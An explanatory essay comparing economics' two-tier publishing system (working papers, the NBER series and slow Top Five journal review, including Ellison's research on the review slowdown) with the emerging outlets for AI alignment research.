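# Economics' working papers and slow journals as a model for alignment research publishing

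## What the two tiers are

In economics, a working paper is a complete research paper that its authors circulate publicly before any journal has reviewed it. Economists also call it a "discussion paper", and people in other sciences say "preprint", usually for a paper on a shared server such as arXiv. Most working papers are intended for a journal, where an editor sends them to referees, experts in the subject who advise on whether to publish and what to change. This process is called peer review, and in economics it often takes years. Unreviewed public circulation is the first tier of the system, and journal publication after peer review is the second.

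### One paper's path

Suppose an economist called Marta Lind wants to know whether free bus passes get teenagers to school more often. Lind, her paper and all the dates are invented, but the steps are ordinary.

- October 2017: Lind, still a PhD student, presents her first results at a department seminar. Someone in the audience points out that the city opened two new schools on the same bus lines in the year the passes came in. She spends the winter separating the two effects.
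- October 2018: She posts the full paper on her website. It is now a working paper. It is also her job market paper, the single paper, usually unpublished, on which employers mainly judge a new economics PhD.
- September 2019: She starts work as an assistant professor, and her tenure clock starts too. This is the fixed number of years (say six) after which the university must give her a permanent post or let her go. Her new department issues the paper in its working paper series. She submits it to one of the "Top Five" journals: the Review of Economic Studies, the Journal of Political Economy, Econometrica, the Quarterly Journal of Economics and the American Economic Review.
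- October 2019: The editor turns the paper down without sending it to referees, which economists call a desk rejection.
- November 2019: She submits to a second journal, a good one that covers only public economics.
- May 2020: Two referee reports arrive with a "revise and resubmit" (R&R), an editor's invitation to change the paper and send it back, with no promise of acceptance. One referee wants data from a second city.
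- January 2021: She sends the paper back with the second city in it. In June the editor asks for smaller changes, which take her until September.
- November 2021: The journal accepts the paper.
- August 2022: The article appears in print.

The usual measure, time to acceptance, runs from first submission at the accepting journal to acceptance there. Lind's was 24 months, which excludes the time she lost at the first journal. That time was short only because the editor rejected the paper without sending it to referees. The working paper was available to readers three years and ten months before the article came out in print.

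An economist would find all of this normal. RePEc (Research Papers in Economics), the open online index of the field's papers, describes several years from submission to publication as quite common (2019). It puts acceptance rates at the best journals below 10%, so many papers go through the process at more than one journal. *The RePEc database and its Russian partner Socionet* (2001) cites a 1993 estimate that already put the time from submission to publication at over three years, not counting rejections.

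### The jobs that publication does

Lind's paper was useful to different people at different dates because publishing does several separate jobs. *Biomedical publishing*, an essay on life science journals, lists review, verification, distribution and correction, and adds that people use a journal's name as a signal when they evaluate research. For economics, it helps to separate six jobs: spreading results, filtering what to read, checking results, improving them, giving credit and keeping a permanent record.

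Economics research spreads mostly through the first tier, working papers. RePEc reports that when a working paper and its journal version are both available through its index, readers download the working paper many times more often. The index is built around working papers and attracts people who want them, so the true gap is probably smaller. But the figures on views and downloads in *Congestion on the Information Superhighway*, a study of one prominent working paper series, also suggest that working papers significantly substitute for journals in spreading research.

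This may work better for famous authors. Ellison's *Is Peer Review in Decline?* (2011) compared what economists at top-ranked US departments published in 1990–1993 and in 2000–2003. In 13 leading field journals (journals that cover one branch of economics), the top five departments went from 86.4 papers to 71.2, with credit split among coauthors, even though the journals were growing. In the Top Five journals, the same departments held roughly steady, at 167.8 and then 164.3, though Harvard's count fell from 49.0 to 32.1. Ellison considered several explanations and found that none fit all the evidence. He thought the most important was probably that famous economists could now post a paper online and count on their names to bring readers, though longer rounds of revision probably mattered too. If he is right about famous economists, those without a famous name or department still need a journal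 to get noticed, and the first tier is a less complete substitute for journals than it appears from the download figures.

Both tiers filter papers, but at very different speeds. Readers choose among working papers by the author, the institution that issued the paper, or an e-mail list for the subject. These are rough guides, and readers have limited attention. *Congestion on the Information Superhighway* found that when more papers come out in a week, each gets fewer downloads and less media coverage. A journal that accepts fewer than one paper in ten is much more selective, but specialists have usually read the paper by the time the journal decides. Its decision is therefore most useful to people outside the specialism, including those who hire.

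Checking happens mainly in the second tier because referees, unlike readers of working papers, have agreed to look for mistakes. But the listener at Lind's seminar caught a serious problem before the paper existed, and some institutions have papers refereed before issuing them because, according to RePEc, their reputation depends in some ways on the papers.

It is harder to say which tier improves a paper. Lind's seminar made the paper better, and the second city presumably did too. But RePEc, which is partial to working papers, notes that authors often prefer their working papers to the published articles, which referees have pushed in unintended directions and editors have cut for space.

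Researchers get credit for having a result first and credit that advances their careers. A dated working paper shows who had a result first, before any referee has reviewed it. *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review* also separates a journal's registration of research from the certification that peer review provides. Career credit depends largely on certification. The job market paper is the main exception, and Lind's employer hired her on one that no journal had yet accepted.

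Journals provide the permanent record. An institution that lists working papers through RePEc stays free to revise or withdraw them, according to *The RePEc database and its Russian partner Socionet*, and one paper may exist in several versions with different numbers in them. A journal article is what researchers call archival, meaning that it is the fixed, final version of record and the same work can't be published in another journal or conference. The two-tier system depends on working papers not being archival, which is why Lind could post hers in 2018 without losing the chance to publish it in a journal. In 2001, there was still considerable confusion among economists about how posting a paper on a central, highly visible site would affect later journal publication.

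### Where working papers came from

Working papers began as paper drafts that economists sent to friends and colleagues. Departments and research institutes then started issuing them in numbered series, which they exchanged with one another and sometimes charged subscribers for, to cover printing and postage. *The creation of internet communities* (Bátiz-Lazo and Krichel, 2010) links the popularity of these series to the growing queue at journals. But economists could read a paper only if their library received the series or an acquaintance sent them a copy. As a result, insiders at well-connected departments knew the current work while others waited for the journals.

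The internet widened access to working papers in stages. Around 1993 Fethy Mili, at the University of Montreal, started an e-mail list announcing the working papers that reached the university's library. Subscribers still had to write to the authors for copies. In April 1993 the WoPEc project began distributing working papers electronically. The Social Science Research Network (SSRN), another large online collection, started charging for its services in the mid-1990s. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US network of selected economists that runs the best-known series, began putting its papers online in full in 1996. RePEc dates from a meeting on 12 May 1997.

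Economists also tried a central archive modelled on arXiv, but it had limited success. One likely reason is that departments and institutes issued working papers in economics, whereas physicists posted their own preprints. Under RePEc, each institution kept its own papers and described them in a common format, so that one index could cover them all. RePEc's designers expected an online system to do better if it improved economists' existing practices than if it tried to replace them. By Bátiz-Lazo and Krichel's count, RePEc listed about 55,000 working papers at the end of 1998 and 369,000 by September 2010. In 2019 it covered more than 5,000 series.

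### Alignment research and its outlets

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems, especially very capable ones, act in line with human values and intentions. The field is much younger than economics. Its researchers work at universities, AI companies and nonprofits, and their writing appears in many different places.

Much alignment research appears first on two linked websites. LessWrong is a public discussion forum. The Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team launched in 2018, is a more selective site for alignment research that runs on the same database. *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, an Alignment Forum guide last updated around 2021, counts 50 to 100 members who can post without review and can promote other people's posts from LessWrong. Anyone else can submit a post, which goes up on LessWrong at once. Within three days the author hears whether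 the Alignment Forum will take it, with at least a sentence of explanation if it won't. Readers vote and comment, and the founders considered the voting a form of peer review.

The AI Alignment Forum welcomes any thought that a researcher would raise with a colleague in the lab or at a workshop, so a post need not be a complete research paper. Some posts are finished studies with proofs or experiments, and others are closer to what Lind said at her seminar in 2017. The same guide describes a hope that the site will serve as the field's archive and library. No economics department has that ambition for its working paper series.

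Alignment researchers also post preprints on arXiv, and AI companies and research groups put out technical reports. Neither needs a referee's approval.

For work related to machine learning, the second tier is usually a conference. Conferences matter more than journals in that field, and they review full papers. When the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) was abandoning the usual routine, it described a process with one deadline a year, all reviewers assigned at once, and all decisions announced together. This process is quicker than an economics journal's, but it tends to give papers to whichever reviewers are available, who may not know the subject. Some conferences have made room for alignment, such as AAAI, a large AI conference that ran a special track on it at its 2026 meeting. Conference workshops also take alignment papers, but they don't offer formal publication that would count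 towards a career.

Journals have played a smaller part. According to the Alignment Journal, a new venue with an interest in criticizing established ones, existing journals can publish alignment work in philosophy, mathematics or computer science, but their editors often don't know the literature or why its problems matter. It also says that feedback on forums and preprints is very uneven, and that all but the most popular work often gets no deep expert review. The journal began inviting selected authors to submit in 2026, and on 22 October MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that it was open to everyone. It is archival in the sense above. With each accepted paper, it plans to publish a reviewer abstract, which is a summary of the paper's content, strengths and limits by one of its reviewers.

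Alignment has a fast, unreviewed tier and the beginnings of a slow, reviewed one. Posts might serve the role that working papers serve in economics, with formal papers following. An alignment researcher who posts a result this winter and submits a paper on it next year would be doing roughly what Lind did.

The analogy is inexact in at least two ways. First, the Alignment Journal requires every submission to be available already on a standard preprint server, and its list names arXiv, SSRN and three others but neither forum. An author with a successful post still has to write the paper and upload it. On that reading, the arXiv preprint is alignment's working paper, and the post comes a step earlier, closer to a seminar. Second, the incentive to publish in a journal differs. Lind went through a desk rejection and two rounds of revision while her tenure clock ran. A researcher at an AI company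 or a nonprofit has no tenure clock, and may have little reason to continue to a journal once the post has reached its readers.

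## The NBER working paper series

Lind's department would issue a working paper by anyone on its staff. The NBER's series, which economists widely regard as the best in the field, is much harder to get into because the NBER selects the authors, although nobody referees their papers.

### Who can post

Only NBER affiliates can submit a paper. An affiliate must have a main post at a North American college or university and be nominated. Each spring the directors of the NBER's research programs and committees of leading scholars review each nominee's research record and potential contribution to the NBER's activities. Tenured professors can become Research Associates if the board approves, and the president appoints junior professors as Faculty Research Fellows. According to the NBER (2021), 70 of the 357 researchers considered for a new affiliation that year received one. After the 2026 appointments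 the NBER had 1,590 Research Associates and 318 Faculty Research Fellows.

The NBER selects affiliates mostly on their past work, and they can then post new papers without refereeing. Their coauthors don't have to be affiliates. Between 2004 and 2019, 5,574 people wrote or cowrote at least two NBER papers. That is about three times the size of the network, and turnover among affiliates probably can't explain the whole difference.

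The NBER is open about how little it vouches for in its working papers. Its help page describes them as preliminary results that the board has not approved, issued to encourage discussion and suggestions before publication. The NBER's *Research Misconduct Policy* (2026) does not cover misconduct accusations against an affiliate over research done solely through the affiliate's home university, even if the NBER issued the working paper.

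### From submission to Monday morning

*It's Good to Be First* (2017), by Feenberg, Ganguli and two colleagues, describes the checks that NBER staff do make. Two of the four worked at or with the NBER. The staff confirm that the paper has not already come out elsewhere, that every author has disclosed funding and financial interests, and that the paper makes no policy recommendations. Under the last rule, Lind could report that free bus passes raised attendance but could not urge the city to keep them. The paper then gets the next number in the series. Staff process papers from Tuesday to Thursday and e-mail the week's batch to subscribers the following Monday. When Feenberg and colleagues wrote, the e-mail had more than 23,000 subscribers, and papers were announced an average of 12 days after submission.

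NBER working papers are less open than arXiv papers or forum posts. According to NBER's *Working Papers* page, they become free to everyone only after 18 months. Until then, they are free to people at subscribing universities, journalists, US government employees and residents of low-income countries, among others. Anyone else can read three free papers a year. The series also isn't a fixed record, since authors have sometimes had papers replaced or removed, according to NBER's *License and Copyright* page.

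The Monday e-mail used to list papers by number, and small delays in processing made the order effectively random. Feenberg and colleagues used this to test whether position mattered, and found that the first paper listed got about 33% more views, 30% more downloads and 27% more citations than the others that week. They think many readers skim the top of the list and are then interrupted. The NBER has randomized the order since September 2015, which distributes the advantage more fairly but doesn't remove it.

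### What a crowded week does to a paper

If readers skim, a paper should also do worse when more papers are released alongside it. The economists Lester Lusher, Wenni Yang and Scott Carrell tested this in *Congestion on the Information Superhighway*, using 16,403 NBER papers from 799 weeks between 2004 and 2019, or about 20 papers a week.

The difficulty is that busy weeks might differ from quiet ones in other ways. Perhaps economists send in weaker papers just before the summer, when everyone is clearing their desk. But affiliates don't know how many others are submitting that week, and the staff checks add delays that nobody can predict. Once the seasons and the long-run growth of the series are out of the way, what remains of the variation in batch size is close to random. The regression is

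$$Y_{pwy} = \alpha + \beta \ln(N_{wy}) + \lambda_w + \lambda_y + \gamma X_p + \varepsilon_{pwy}$$

Here $Y_{pwy}$ is an outcome, such as downloads, for paper $p$, released in week $w$ of year $y$, and $N_{wy}$ is the number of papers in that week's batch. $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_y$ control for differences between calendar weeks and between years. $X_p$ covers the paper's length, its research program, its number of authors and their earlier NBER output. Most outcomes are in logs. The coefficient of interest, $\beta$, should be negative if larger batches hurt a paper's outcomes.

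It was negative for every outcome in this table:

| Outcome | Average paper | Doubled batch, as reported | Doubled batch, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract views in six months | 43 | −4.7% | −3.2% |
| Downloads in six months | 35 | −5.9% | −4.0% |
| Any media coverage | 15% of papers | −4.7 points | −3.3 points |
| Media attention score | 1.49 | −10.6% | −7.1% |
| Eventual publication | 74% of papers | −2.1 points | −1.5 points |
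| Citations | 19 | −7.5% | −5.1% |

The last column corrects the effect sizes that Lusher and colleagues report. They read $\beta$ as the effect of doubling the batch, but doubling a number raises its natural log by only 0.69, so the effects are roughly 30% smaller than they report. For instance, media coverage falls by a little over a fifth, whereas they report a fall of over 30%.

Doubling the batch size is also a large change compared with the usual variation. The average paper came out in a batch of 23.5, and batch sizes had a standard deviation of about eight papers. Adding eight papers to such a batch would lower a paper's chance of publication by about 0.6 percentage points and its citations by about 2%. An author would never notice an effect this small, but it could add up over a whole series.

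The media result holds up in every check, and it has no clear relation to the size of the following week's batch, which should be irrelevant. The citation result is less robust. When only weeks within the same month are compared, the coefficient in the study's *Online Appendix* is −0.023 with a standard error of 0.028, which is indistinguishable from zero. Lusher and colleagues say that this check confirms their main findings, but that seems too strong for citations. For abstract views, next week's batch appears to matter nearly as much as this week's (−0.036 against −0.047). That could be a warning sign, or it could be real crowding, since readers who haven't got to one Monday's e-mail soon receive another.

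The estimated effect on publication is about the same size in most of the checks, but it is imprecise. It's also unclear how being released on a busy Monday would keep a paper out of the journals years later, though fewer readers may mean fewer comments and seminar invitations. Published papers from crowded weeks appeared in journals of about the same rank as those from other weeks.

Crowding hurt papers by highly cited authors about as much as the rest, which makes it more worrying than if only weak papers lost readers. The most cited papers may even have lost more. When a batch doubled in size, the estimated citation loss was about 9% at the 90th percentile and 3% at the median, though both figures are rough. Even when a series selects its authors, readers still have to choose among the papers, and apparently they don't choose very well.

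These findings have two limits. First, the views and downloads come from RePEc, which captures only a small part of NBER readership. On the NBER's own site, Feenberg and colleagues counted an average of 921 views and 195 downloads per paper. Second, the study measures the effects of unexpected weekly changes in batch size. Readers could adapt to permanently larger batches, and some already have. About half of the e-mail's subscribers had chosen to hear only about certain topics or keywords.

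### Outside the network

An economist at a European university or a central bank can't be an NBER affiliate, however good their work. In Europe, the CEPR, IZA and CESifo networks run well-known series, but they also admit members by invitation. Everyone else can use their department's series, if it has one, or the open collections: SSRN, arXiv and the Munich Personal RePEc Archive (MPRA), which takes papers from people without a suitable institution.

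Papers in the selective series are cited more on average than papers in these open series. Dividing citations by papers gives about 14 for CEPR and 8 for IZA, against 3 for MPRA and 2 for arXiv. MPRA and arXiv have far more papers, which helps them come close behind in one RePEc ranking of working paper series, where CEPR and IZA are fourth and fifth, MPRA is sixth and arXiv eighth. Some of the gap in citations per paper must come from who the authors are and how old the papers are, so it doesn't show what the same paper would gain by moving from one series to another.

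Bürgi and Wohlrabe (2021), in *Working Papers, Journal Articles, and Citations*, make a somewhat closer comparison by looking only at articles published in the Top Five journals. Among about 3,000 such articles from 2000 to 2010, those that had circulated as working papers received 25% more citations on average. Early circulation probably helps, if only because people can start citing the paper sooner, but authors with access to a prominent series may also be better known to begin with.

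Lusher and colleagues suspect that crowding is worse in the open series, where nothing limits entry. They had no data on this, but it is plausible. An unknown author in an open series has neither the NBER's name nor a place in its Monday e-mail.

### Papers that stay working papers

Although the NBER selects its authors, 26% of the working papers it issued from 2004 to 2017 had not been published. Other networks have similar rates. Of the 28,877 papers that the NBER, CEPR, IZA and CESifo issued between 2000 and 2012, an estimated 66.5% reached a journal and about 8% became book chapters, while about a quarter showed no trace of publication. According to RePEc's automatic links, the four series had nearly the same share of papers in journals, so the NBER's standing doesn't seem to come from a higher publication rate, though its papers may go to better journals.

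The missing quarter is probably an overestimate. RePEc links a working paper to its journal version mainly by title, and based on those links alone, only about half of the 28,877 papers seemed to have reached a journal. A hand search for 400 of the unmatched papers found journal versions of 36%, many with substantially different titles. The NBER version of the congestion study, for example, had the subtitle "Does Economics Have a Working Papers Problem?", which the journal version replaced with a phrase about inefficiencies. Some of the later NBER papers may also have been waiting for a decision at the time of the count, because the journals are so slow.

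The fate of the rest is mostly unknown. Some authors probably found a mistake or ran out of journals to try. Others may have stopped because the working paper had already done what they wanted. An unpublished paper can have plenty of readers. Among NBER papers that did reach a journal, the working paper got about twice as many downloads on RePEc in its first year as the article did in its own first year, but only slightly more abstract views. This comparison is rough because RePEc doesn't count reading on the journals' own sites or the NBER's.

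### When a name is enough

Ellison thought that well-known economists were increasingly in this position. The internet brought them readers, so journals mainly offered them certification, and he proposed a test of how much that was worth. The test compares a paper that has just appeared in a given journal with the same author's newest working paper, not yet submitted anywhere. If you can't say which is likely to be better, the journal's name adds little to the author's as a sign of quality. Ellison thought that even good field journals would add little for many professors in top departments, but that the Top Five still added something for nearly everyone.

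Harvard is Ellison's most striking case. Its count of Top Five papers fell by a third, but citations suggest its economists were being read more over the same period. A set of 21 economics journals cited the average Harvard economist 18.9 times in 1994 and 31.2 times in 2004. Harvard's articles in leading journals weren't cited unusually often for those journals, so Ellison concluded that the growth came from work outside them, including working papers that might later be published there.

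He also estimated how many fewer citations a paper got in a field journal than in a top general one. For authors in the top five departments, his coefficients imply a gap of about 53% in the early 1990s and about 25% a decade later. For authors outside the top ten departments, the gap went from 58% to 64%. The place of publication thus came to matter less for the first group and, if anything, more for the second. This would be expected if the first tier works best for authors who already have readers. Another possible explanation is that the top departments had begun sending only their best specialist papers to field journals.

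Other evidence fits less well. Economists with strong publication records outside the top departments did not withdraw from the journals, which suggests that the department's reputation mattered more than the author's. Slower and more demanding review could also explain part of the shift, because economists in top departments mostly kept up their output in journals that invite papers or review them lightly. Ellison also looked at the CVs of young tenured professors at Harvard. Their average number of papers outside the usual refereed economics journals, in places like conference volumes, rose from 1.1 in 1990–1993 to 7.5 in 2000–2003, but there were only six professors in the first group and five in the second.

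Ellison's update for 2008 was mixed. Harvard had 8.75 papers in the Top Five that year, slightly above its yearly average in the early 2000s, while the other four top departments had dropped from 8.2 papers each to 5.1. One year is weak evidence, and Ellison called the changes up to then modest. But he worried that if the best-known authors left a journal, publishing there would become a weaker sign of quality, which would give the next group a reason to leave. Younger economists, who most need that sign, would then benefit less from publishing there.

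Ellison's own paper came out as an NBER working paper in 2007. *Economic Inquiry*, a journal outside the Top Five, published it online in March 2010 and in print in July 2011. In the acknowledgements, he thanks two people for mentioning the paper on their blogs.

### Whether AI is flooding the series

AI tools can now draft much of a paper, so a first tier without referees seems easy to flood with submissions. In *The number of economics papers is not exploding on arXiv* (2026), Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, an economist and NBER Faculty Research Fellow who blogs as paulgp, checked paper counts for signs of this. Since most series were growing long before AI, he compared growth rates before and after 2024.

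| Series | Yearly growth, 2022–2024 | Yearly growth, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv, economics | 14% | 19% |
| arXiv, statistics | 9% | 14% |
| arXiv, machine learning | 18% | 18% |
| NBER | 5% | 9% |

He saw a clear acceleration only in SSRN, where growth rose from roughly 5% a year to about 10%. SSRN is also his weakest source, because it doesn't publish convenient counts and he had to reconstruct the totals from a handful of archived web pages. He also warns that sorting arXiv papers by the date of their last update, instead of the date they first appeared, shows a false recent surge.

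The machine learning figure is surprising because researchers in that field had these tools early and know how to use them. Perhaps they spend the saved time on better papers, or on other work. But a two-year average can hide a jump in the last few months, and this one may already be out of date. arXiv's monthly submissions across all subjects roughly doubled in the two years to September 2026, and in October the site capped how many papers one person may submit.

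The NBER has some protection against a flood of papers, since they would have to come from its affiliates and their coauthors. Between the 2021 and 2026 appointments, the network grew from 1,650 people to 1,908, or about 3% a year. Its output has lately grown by 9% a year, so papers per affiliate are probably rising. At that rate, the weekly batch would double in about eight years, compared with 14 years at the earlier growth rate of 5%.

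Journals could be flooded even if the working paper series were not, since an author can submit a paper without posting it. Goldsmith-Pinkham looked at submissions to the *American Economic Review* and four other journals of the American Economic Association (AEA). Submissions have risen in recent years, but the *Review* was still below its 2018 peak in 2025. The clearest new growth was at two AEA journals that cover applied economics and economic policy. He suspects that higher fees explain part of the earlier dip. Between 2015 and 2020, the submission fee rose from $100 to $200 for AEA members and from $200 to $300 for others. If fees of that size deter submissions, editors could slow a flood by raising them.

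## Review at the five leading economics journals

Economics journals were slow long before AI could write papers. In the early 1970s, top journals usually took six to nine months to accept a paper. By the late 1990s, they took about two years. In *The Slowdown of the Economics Publishing Process*, Ellison (2002) documented the change with records on more than 5,000 papers, but his attempts to explain it mostly failed.

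### From nine months to two years

The table gives the mean time to acceptance, in months, at each of the Top Five, starting with the journal that was fastest in 1999.

| Journal | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly Journal of Economics | 8.1 | 12.7 | 22.0 | 13.0 |
| Journal of Political Economy | – | 9.5 | 13.3 | 20.3 |
| American Economic Review | – | 13.5 | 12.7 | 21.1 |
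| Econometrica | 8.8 | 14.0 | 22.9 | 26.3 |
| Review of Economic Studies | 10.9 | 21.5 | 21.2 | 28.8 |

The figure given for the *American Economic Review* in 1980 is from 1979. The figures for *Econometrica* are slightly too low because they leave out the journal's check of the final version. Most other economics journals also slowed down, as did some in neighbouring fields. The *Journal of Finance*, for instance, went from 6.5 months in 1979 to 18.6 in 1999.

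Slow referees explain only part of the slowdown. Authors at *Econometrica* waited no longer for a first decision in the late 1990s than in the late 1970s. At the *American Economic Review*, slower first decisions made up only about 15% of the slowdown after 1986. At the *Journal of Political Economy*, they account for at least a quarter of the extra time that accepted papers took in 1995 compared with 1979.

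The largest part of the slowdown came from revisions. Ellison read through the old index cards of the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* and found that in 1940, 1950 and 1960 its authors made fewer than one revision on average and were accepted in under four months. Editors mostly accepted or rejected a paper as submitted, or accepted it on condition of some changes. By 1997 the average was two revisions, both before any acceptance. A senior economist told Ellison that as a young man he would never have listed a revise-and-resubmit on his résumé, because he would have been embarrassed that something was wrong with the paper.

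Papers can go through more revision without taking longer to be accepted. The editors who took over the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 1991 answered first submissions faster and judged many revisions themselves instead of sending them back to referees. From 1990 to 1997, the average number of revisions rose from 1.7 to 2.0, but the mean time to acceptance fell from 22.0 months to 11.6.

### What Ellison could explain

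Ellison considered several changes in the profession that might have slowed review. For each, he asked whether the change had happened and whether the papers it affected took longer.

He found little evidence that the journals had once accepted papers by well-connected authors with little scrutiny and later began to read everyone's with care. The leading authors and departments had kept about the same share of papers in the top journals since 1970, and prestigious authors did not get through review any faster.

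Papers had become longer and had more authors, both of which slow review. Ellison attributed about two months of the slowdown to length and a week or two to coauthorship. If economics had also become much harder to understand, economists should have specialized more, but he found no such trend in what they published in top journals. Papers also moved no faster when the editor was an expert on their subject.

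Submissions had grown too little for overworked editors to explain the slowdown. Competition for space was a more promising explanation, because articles in the top journals were increasingly cited more than those elsewhere, and some of these journals were publishing fewer articles. Journals that rose in the citation rankings also seemed to slow down more, and Ellison attributed three or four months of the slowdown to this. That is the largest part he could explain, but the estimate is shaky because it depends on leaving out the *Quarterly Journal* in the 1990s, which rose in the rankings while it was speeding up. Across all 45 changes that he observed at individual journals, usually from one decade to the next, he found no relation between a journal's rise and its speed. He had a reason for the exclusion, since fast decisions may have attracted better papers to the journal.

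His last explanation is that once economists could read new research as working papers, journals had less reason to hurry and could concentrate on certifying quality. Word processors and statistical software had also made revisions less work for authors. If these changes mattered, editors should have chosen to ask for more revisions. None of the editors Ellison spoke to described such a choice, and most had not noticed how much longer review had become. The editors of the *Journal of Political Economy* did notice some of the slowdown, and in 1981 they called it "a most unsatisfactory trend". Easier computing should also have led to more revision of empirical papers than of theoretical ones, since only empirical papers have regressions to rerun. Within each journal, however, the two kinds spent about the same time in review. Ellison still thought that these changes explained part of the slowdown,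 though he couldn't measure how much.

At most of the top journals, the slowdown was 12 to 18 months. The parts Ellison could quantify add up to 5 to 6.5 months, and he concluded that well over half of the slowdown was unexplained. That conclusion is fair for the middle of his ranges, but at the extremes the explained share could be as low as 29% or as high as 54%.

### How referees' standards could drift

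Ellison suggested instead that referees' idea of a normal request might have drifted, without anyone deciding on the slowdown or any outside change forcing it. In *Evolving Standards for Academic Publishing* (2002), he built a model of how this could happen, which he called the q-r theory.

In the model, every paper has two kinds of quality. The importance of its main idea is q. Everything that authors typically improve in revision is r: extra checks, extensions, clearer writing, a fuller account of related research. In Lind's paper, the finding about bus passes is q and the second city is r. Economists share a social norm about how to weigh the two, and under this norm a paper deserves publication if

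$$\alpha q + (1-\alpha)\, r \ge z$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight on ideas, between 0 and 1, and $z$ is the bar that a paper has to clear. Events then run in a fixed order:

1. Authors decide how much of their time to spend on the idea. More time tends to give a higher q, but luck matters too.
2. Referees judge q correctly and tell the authors how much r the paper would need to reach the bar.
3. Authors spend some or all of their remaining time on r, again with some luck in the result. They can no longer change q.
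4. The editor ranks the papers by the same formula and accepts the best ones until the journal is full.

In Ellison's main example, the journal has room for 30% of papers, and q and r count equally. Authors then spend about 83% of their time on the idea and keep 17% for revision. The bar works out at a total of about 1.01 for q and r together. An author who uses all the remaining time ends up with an r between 0.33 and 0.53, depending on luck. With those numbers, three invented papers would fare like this:

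| Importance of the idea (q) | r that referees ask for | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.61 | Out of reach, so the author doesn't revise |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | The author revises as much as possible and succeeds about 60% of the time |
| 0.75 | 0.26 | The author uses about half the remaining time and is sure to succeed |

Papers with middling ideas therefore get the most revision. Authors whose papers are narrowly rejected have revised them as much as they can, and those papers have a higher average r than the accepted ones.

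The model does not determine what $\alpha$ should be. A profession could put almost all the weight on ideas or almost all of it on polish, and either norm could persist if everyone expected it.

The drift starts when referees ask for slightly too much. Suppose they believe the bar is 1.07, but the journal can fill its pages only by accepting papers below that. Lind referees a paper with a q of 0.58 and asks for an r of 0.49. The authors work as hard as they can but reach only 0.46. She expects a rejection, but too few papers have reached 1.07, so the editor accepts this one. Meanwhile, the referees of her own new paper, which has a q of 0.80, have asked for an r of 0.27.

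Lind's own paper had to reach a total of 1.07, while the other got in with 1.04. A lower bar alone wouldn't explain the difference, but both cases fit if ideas count for slightly less than she believed, so that an extra 0.22 of q makes up for only 0.19 of r. Referees in the model reason the same way, except that they share their experiences and fit a norm to all of them. Surprise acceptances go to papers with mid-range ideas, because authors with the best ideas clear the bar anyway and authors with the worst don't resubmit. Referees therefore keep seeing modest ideas with a lot of polish get in, and they infer that polish matters.

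If that were all, referees would soon find the right bar and the drift would stop. But Ellison also assumes authors are a little vain and think their first version was slightly better than it was. Lind therefore believes her referees pushed her to an r of 0.28 when they asked for 0.27. As a referee, she holds others to the standard she thinks she met. The bar is again too high, the editor again has to accept some polished papers with middling ideas, and everyone shifts a little more weight to r. In a simulation with a bias of this size, $\alpha$ falls from 0.8 to 0.4 over about 200 rounds of submission and review. It stops falling once no idea is good enough to guarantee acceptance.

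The theory would also work if referees asked for slightly too much for some reason other than vanity, such as wanting to impress the editor with a long list of requests. But Ellison conceded that the theory is fragile, because many small changes to the model would remove the drift.

Some evidence fits the idea that review times follow custom. In the 1990s, the Top Five took an average of 25.7 months to accept econometrics papers and 14.4 months to accept urban economics papers. Fields with slow reviews in the Top Five tended to have them in their own specialist journals too, with a correlation of 0.81 across 11 fields. Times also varied widely between neighbouring branches of economic theory, from 16.9 months for welfare economics to 27.9 for general equilibrium, which counts against the explanation that some fields are slower because they are harder.

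Ellison also found signs that journals trade q against r. In each decade, papers that later attracted more citations, or that editors placed nearer the front of an issue, had spent less time in review, as we would expect if journals demand less polishing of papers with better ideas. If journals had come to give ideas less weight, this pattern should have weakened over time, but if anything it became stronger. Citations and placement may have become better measures of q, which would make the decades harder to compare. Even so, the theory's main prediction has no direct support. The theory explains how a profession could end up with a review process that nobody wanted, but it doesn't establish that this happened in economics.

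If custom is what makes review slow, economists could speed it up by agreeing to ask for less. Ellison found this hopeful and suggested that they discuss what standards they would like. Four economics associations have since appointed a committee on the publication process, and the Econometric Society's *Release of Joint Committee report, "Improving the Publication Process in Economics"* (2025) presents the committee's recommendations as a way to encourage that discussion.

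### Review times since 2000

Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson (2022), in *Publishing Economics*, compared economics with other fields in 2012–13 and again in 2020. The economics journals they studied are four of the Top Five and the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, another leading general journal. The other social science journals are one in political science and two in psychology. *PNAS* is the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The table gives times to acceptance in months, and one article in ten took longer than the 90th percentile.

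| Journals | Mean, 2012–13 | 90th percentile, 2012–13 | Mean, 2020 | 90th percentile, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 24.7 | 42 | 26.4 | 50 |
| Other social science | 12.8 | 22 | 14.4 | 24 |
| *Nature* and *PNAS* | 5.8 | 9 | 7.2 | 13 |

The median economics article in 2020 took longer than about 85% of articles in the other social science journals and 97% of those in *Nature* and *PNAS*. The pandemic can't have affected the economics figures much, since the journals had accepted 87% of these articles by the start of April 2020. The slowest article in the 2012–13 sample took seven years and five months.

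Natural science papers are shorter, which makes them easier to review, and their journals have more space. Selectivity is a less convincing explanation for why economics journals are slower. *Nature* accepted about 8% of submissions when Hadavand and colleagues wrote, and the Top Five averaged 6%, so a journal can evidently reject more than nine papers in ten without taking two years over the rest.

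Three of the Top Five also gave Hadavand and colleagues the full history of each article published in 2012 and 2013, 241 in all. These took an average of 22.2 months, about 10 with the journal and 12 with the authors. The fastest of the three journals averaged 15.4 months and the slowest 26.3. Counting the first submission as a round, 27% of the articles went through two rounds, 51% through three and 22% through four. Well-cited and senior authors did not go through fewer rounds.

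Authors accounted for much of the longest waits. Articles in the middle of the range spent about 10 months with the journal and 10 with the authors, while the slowest tenth spent 18 months with the journal and 26 with the authors. Of all authors, 56% took over six months to return their first revision, and a quarter took over a year. Hadavand and colleagues suspect procrastination, because they think very few revisions involve six months of actual work. Lind's delay had a different cause, since getting data from a second city took eight months.

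They also write that authors account for over half of the variation in waiting times at each of the three journals. Their figures support this for only two, where the authors' share is 86% and 59%. At the third it is about 26%, and delays at the journal matter more.

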